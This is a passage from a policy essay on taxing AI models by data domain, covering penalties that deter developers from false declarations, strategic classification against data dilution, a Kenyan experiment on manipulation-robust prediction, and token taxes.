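Most importers declare a category themselves without asking for a ruling, and customs may audit them years later. American importers generally have to keep records for five years. An AI developer would need to keep copies of the model, digital fingerprints of the data and, under a purpose test, its contracts and sales presentations.

Suppose a false declaration saves an amount S in tax. With probability p the tax office discovers it and collects the unpaid tax plus a penalty F. For a company that cares only about expected profit, lying pays if

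S > p × (S + F)

Under the illustrative schedule, S is $2.9 million for a model that cost $10 million to train. If the chance of detection is 10%, tax plus penalty must reach $29 million to deter the lie. The penalty alone would be $26.1 million, more than two and a half times the training cost.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the unpaid tax | Lowest chance of detection that deters lying |
|---|---|
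| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |

Most real penalties are near the top of this table. Britain's ordinary maximum penalty for a deliberate and concealed error in a domestic tax return is 100% of the tax. American customs law allows penalties of up to twice the lost duty for negligence, four times the lost duty for gross negligence, and the full value of the goods for fraud.

A larger penalty may not help if the company cannot pay it. A startup with $8 million in assets can lose only $8 million, so the chance of detection would have to be at least 36% to deter it, however large the statutory penalty. Directors who risk prison or their reputations may be more cautious than the formula implies.

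Better detection reduces the penalty a government needs. If random checks of a signed training record gave the 99.3% chance of detection calculated earlier, the unpaid tax plus a penalty of about $20,000 would be enough to deter the lie.

Severe penalties should apply only to false statements of fact. A developer might disclose everything and think it has an 80% chance of winning a dispute over the word "primarily". If losing would cost it $29 million, claiming the low rate would carry an expected loss of $5.8 million, so it would pay the extra $2.9 million even though it probably didn't owe it. Penalties have no effect on developers that actually dilute their data and report it honestly.

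### Rules that allow for gaming

Another approach, which computer scientists call strategic classification, is to predict how people will respond to a rule and adjust the rule in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people and wants to classify them correctly by their original features. Contestant sees the rule and will change their own features if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort it takes. For example, children from homes with many books do better at school, but if a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents would buy books nobody reads. If the school knows how many books a parent would buy to get a child in, it can raise the required number by that much.

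The same reasoning applies to the line in the illustrative schedule. A developer gains from diluting by tokens if the extra text adds less than about 29% to its training cost. If the legislature wants to charge 30% on models whose undiluted mix is more than half biological, it can set the legal line at about 39%. A model that starts above 50% would need so much extra text to get below 39% that dilution would cost more than it saves, so its developer pays the high rate. A model that starts between 39% and 50% can still profitably dilute to reach the low rate.

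The adjusted line sorts models by their original mix, but the developer of a $10 million model that starts at 45% has to spend about $1.6 million on unwanted text to get the rate the legislature intended. Jury's score in the game doesn't include this waste, because it counts only correct decisions.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn nearly optimal rules when the cost of a change has a simple form, as with the price of extra books. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, although they had only rough estimates of the spammers' costs.

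When costs are more complicated, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding rules that are only locally best, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. If a tax uses only two or three measured traits, a computer can search the possible rules, so not knowing developers' costs is likely to be a bigger obstacle.

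### An experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured such costs in an experiment with more than 1,500 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as having a high income or some other trait based on their calls and texts.

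The researchers first offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as sending more texts, to find out how easily people changed them. Their model assumes that changing a behaviour by an amount Δ costs a person ½cΔ², so someone who earns β per unit of change will change the behaviour by β/c. The value of c was very low for texts sent and much higher for calls made. By these estimates, an ordinary statistical rule for guessing income would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one extra call.

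The adjusted rule accounted for this. For income, it put nearly three-quarters less weight on texts sent and about an eighth less on calls. It also gave some weight to evening texts, which were harder to change. The researchers then used both kinds of rule to pay people, sometimes revealing the formula and sometimes keeping it secret. The table shows the typical error in payments across all the traits.

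| | Formula secret | Formula revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%, while the adjusted rule, when revealed, had an error only 9.3% above that of the secret ordinary rule. For the income rule alone, however, the difference between the two revealed versions was not statistically significant. How well a rule performs once revealed matters for a tax because a government has to publish its tax rules.

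Participants could earn at most about $10 a week, and phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in their incomes. A company with $2.9 million at stake would try harder and could hire experts. A tax office also couldn't pay developers random amounts to alter their training data. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that market prices could sometimes replace the experiment. That might work for dilution, since the price of computing is well known. People's guesses are less reliable. When the researchers asked 171 people how hard each behaviour was to change, their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs.

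The adjusted rule gave less weight to behaviours that are easy to change, but did not always drop them. A tax office could likewise treat a developer's description of its model as weak evidence and give more weight to the tokens in the training record.

### Taxes that need no domain label

A government could avoid disputes about domains by taxing training compute regardless of domain. Developers would then have no reason to label DNA data as text. But a small biology model would be taxed very little even if it were dangerous, and that problem was the reason for considering taxes by domain.

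*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected by the government at the point of sale. Auditors would first check token counts from outside and could then inspect the model itself. The tax would apply where customers use a model, so a company could not escape it by moving its computers abroad. The proposal is meant to replace lost tax revenue and protect living standards if AI displaces workers, and it does not try to price biological risk.

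Even a tax of a fixed amount per token would need to define a token. Otherwise, a provider could redesign its tokenizer so that each token held five letters on average instead of four, which would cut its tax by a fifth. Counting bytes instead of tokens would prevent this.

For dangerous biology, a larger problem is that a token tax applies only to sales. A company that uses its own protein model sells no tokens, and neither does a laboratory that gives its model away. Faivre and Cen recommend taxing close to production when harm is hard to reverse, and give the example of powerful models released without safeguards. Once a developer publishes such a model, people can run it on their own computers without buying tokens, so no token tax is due.
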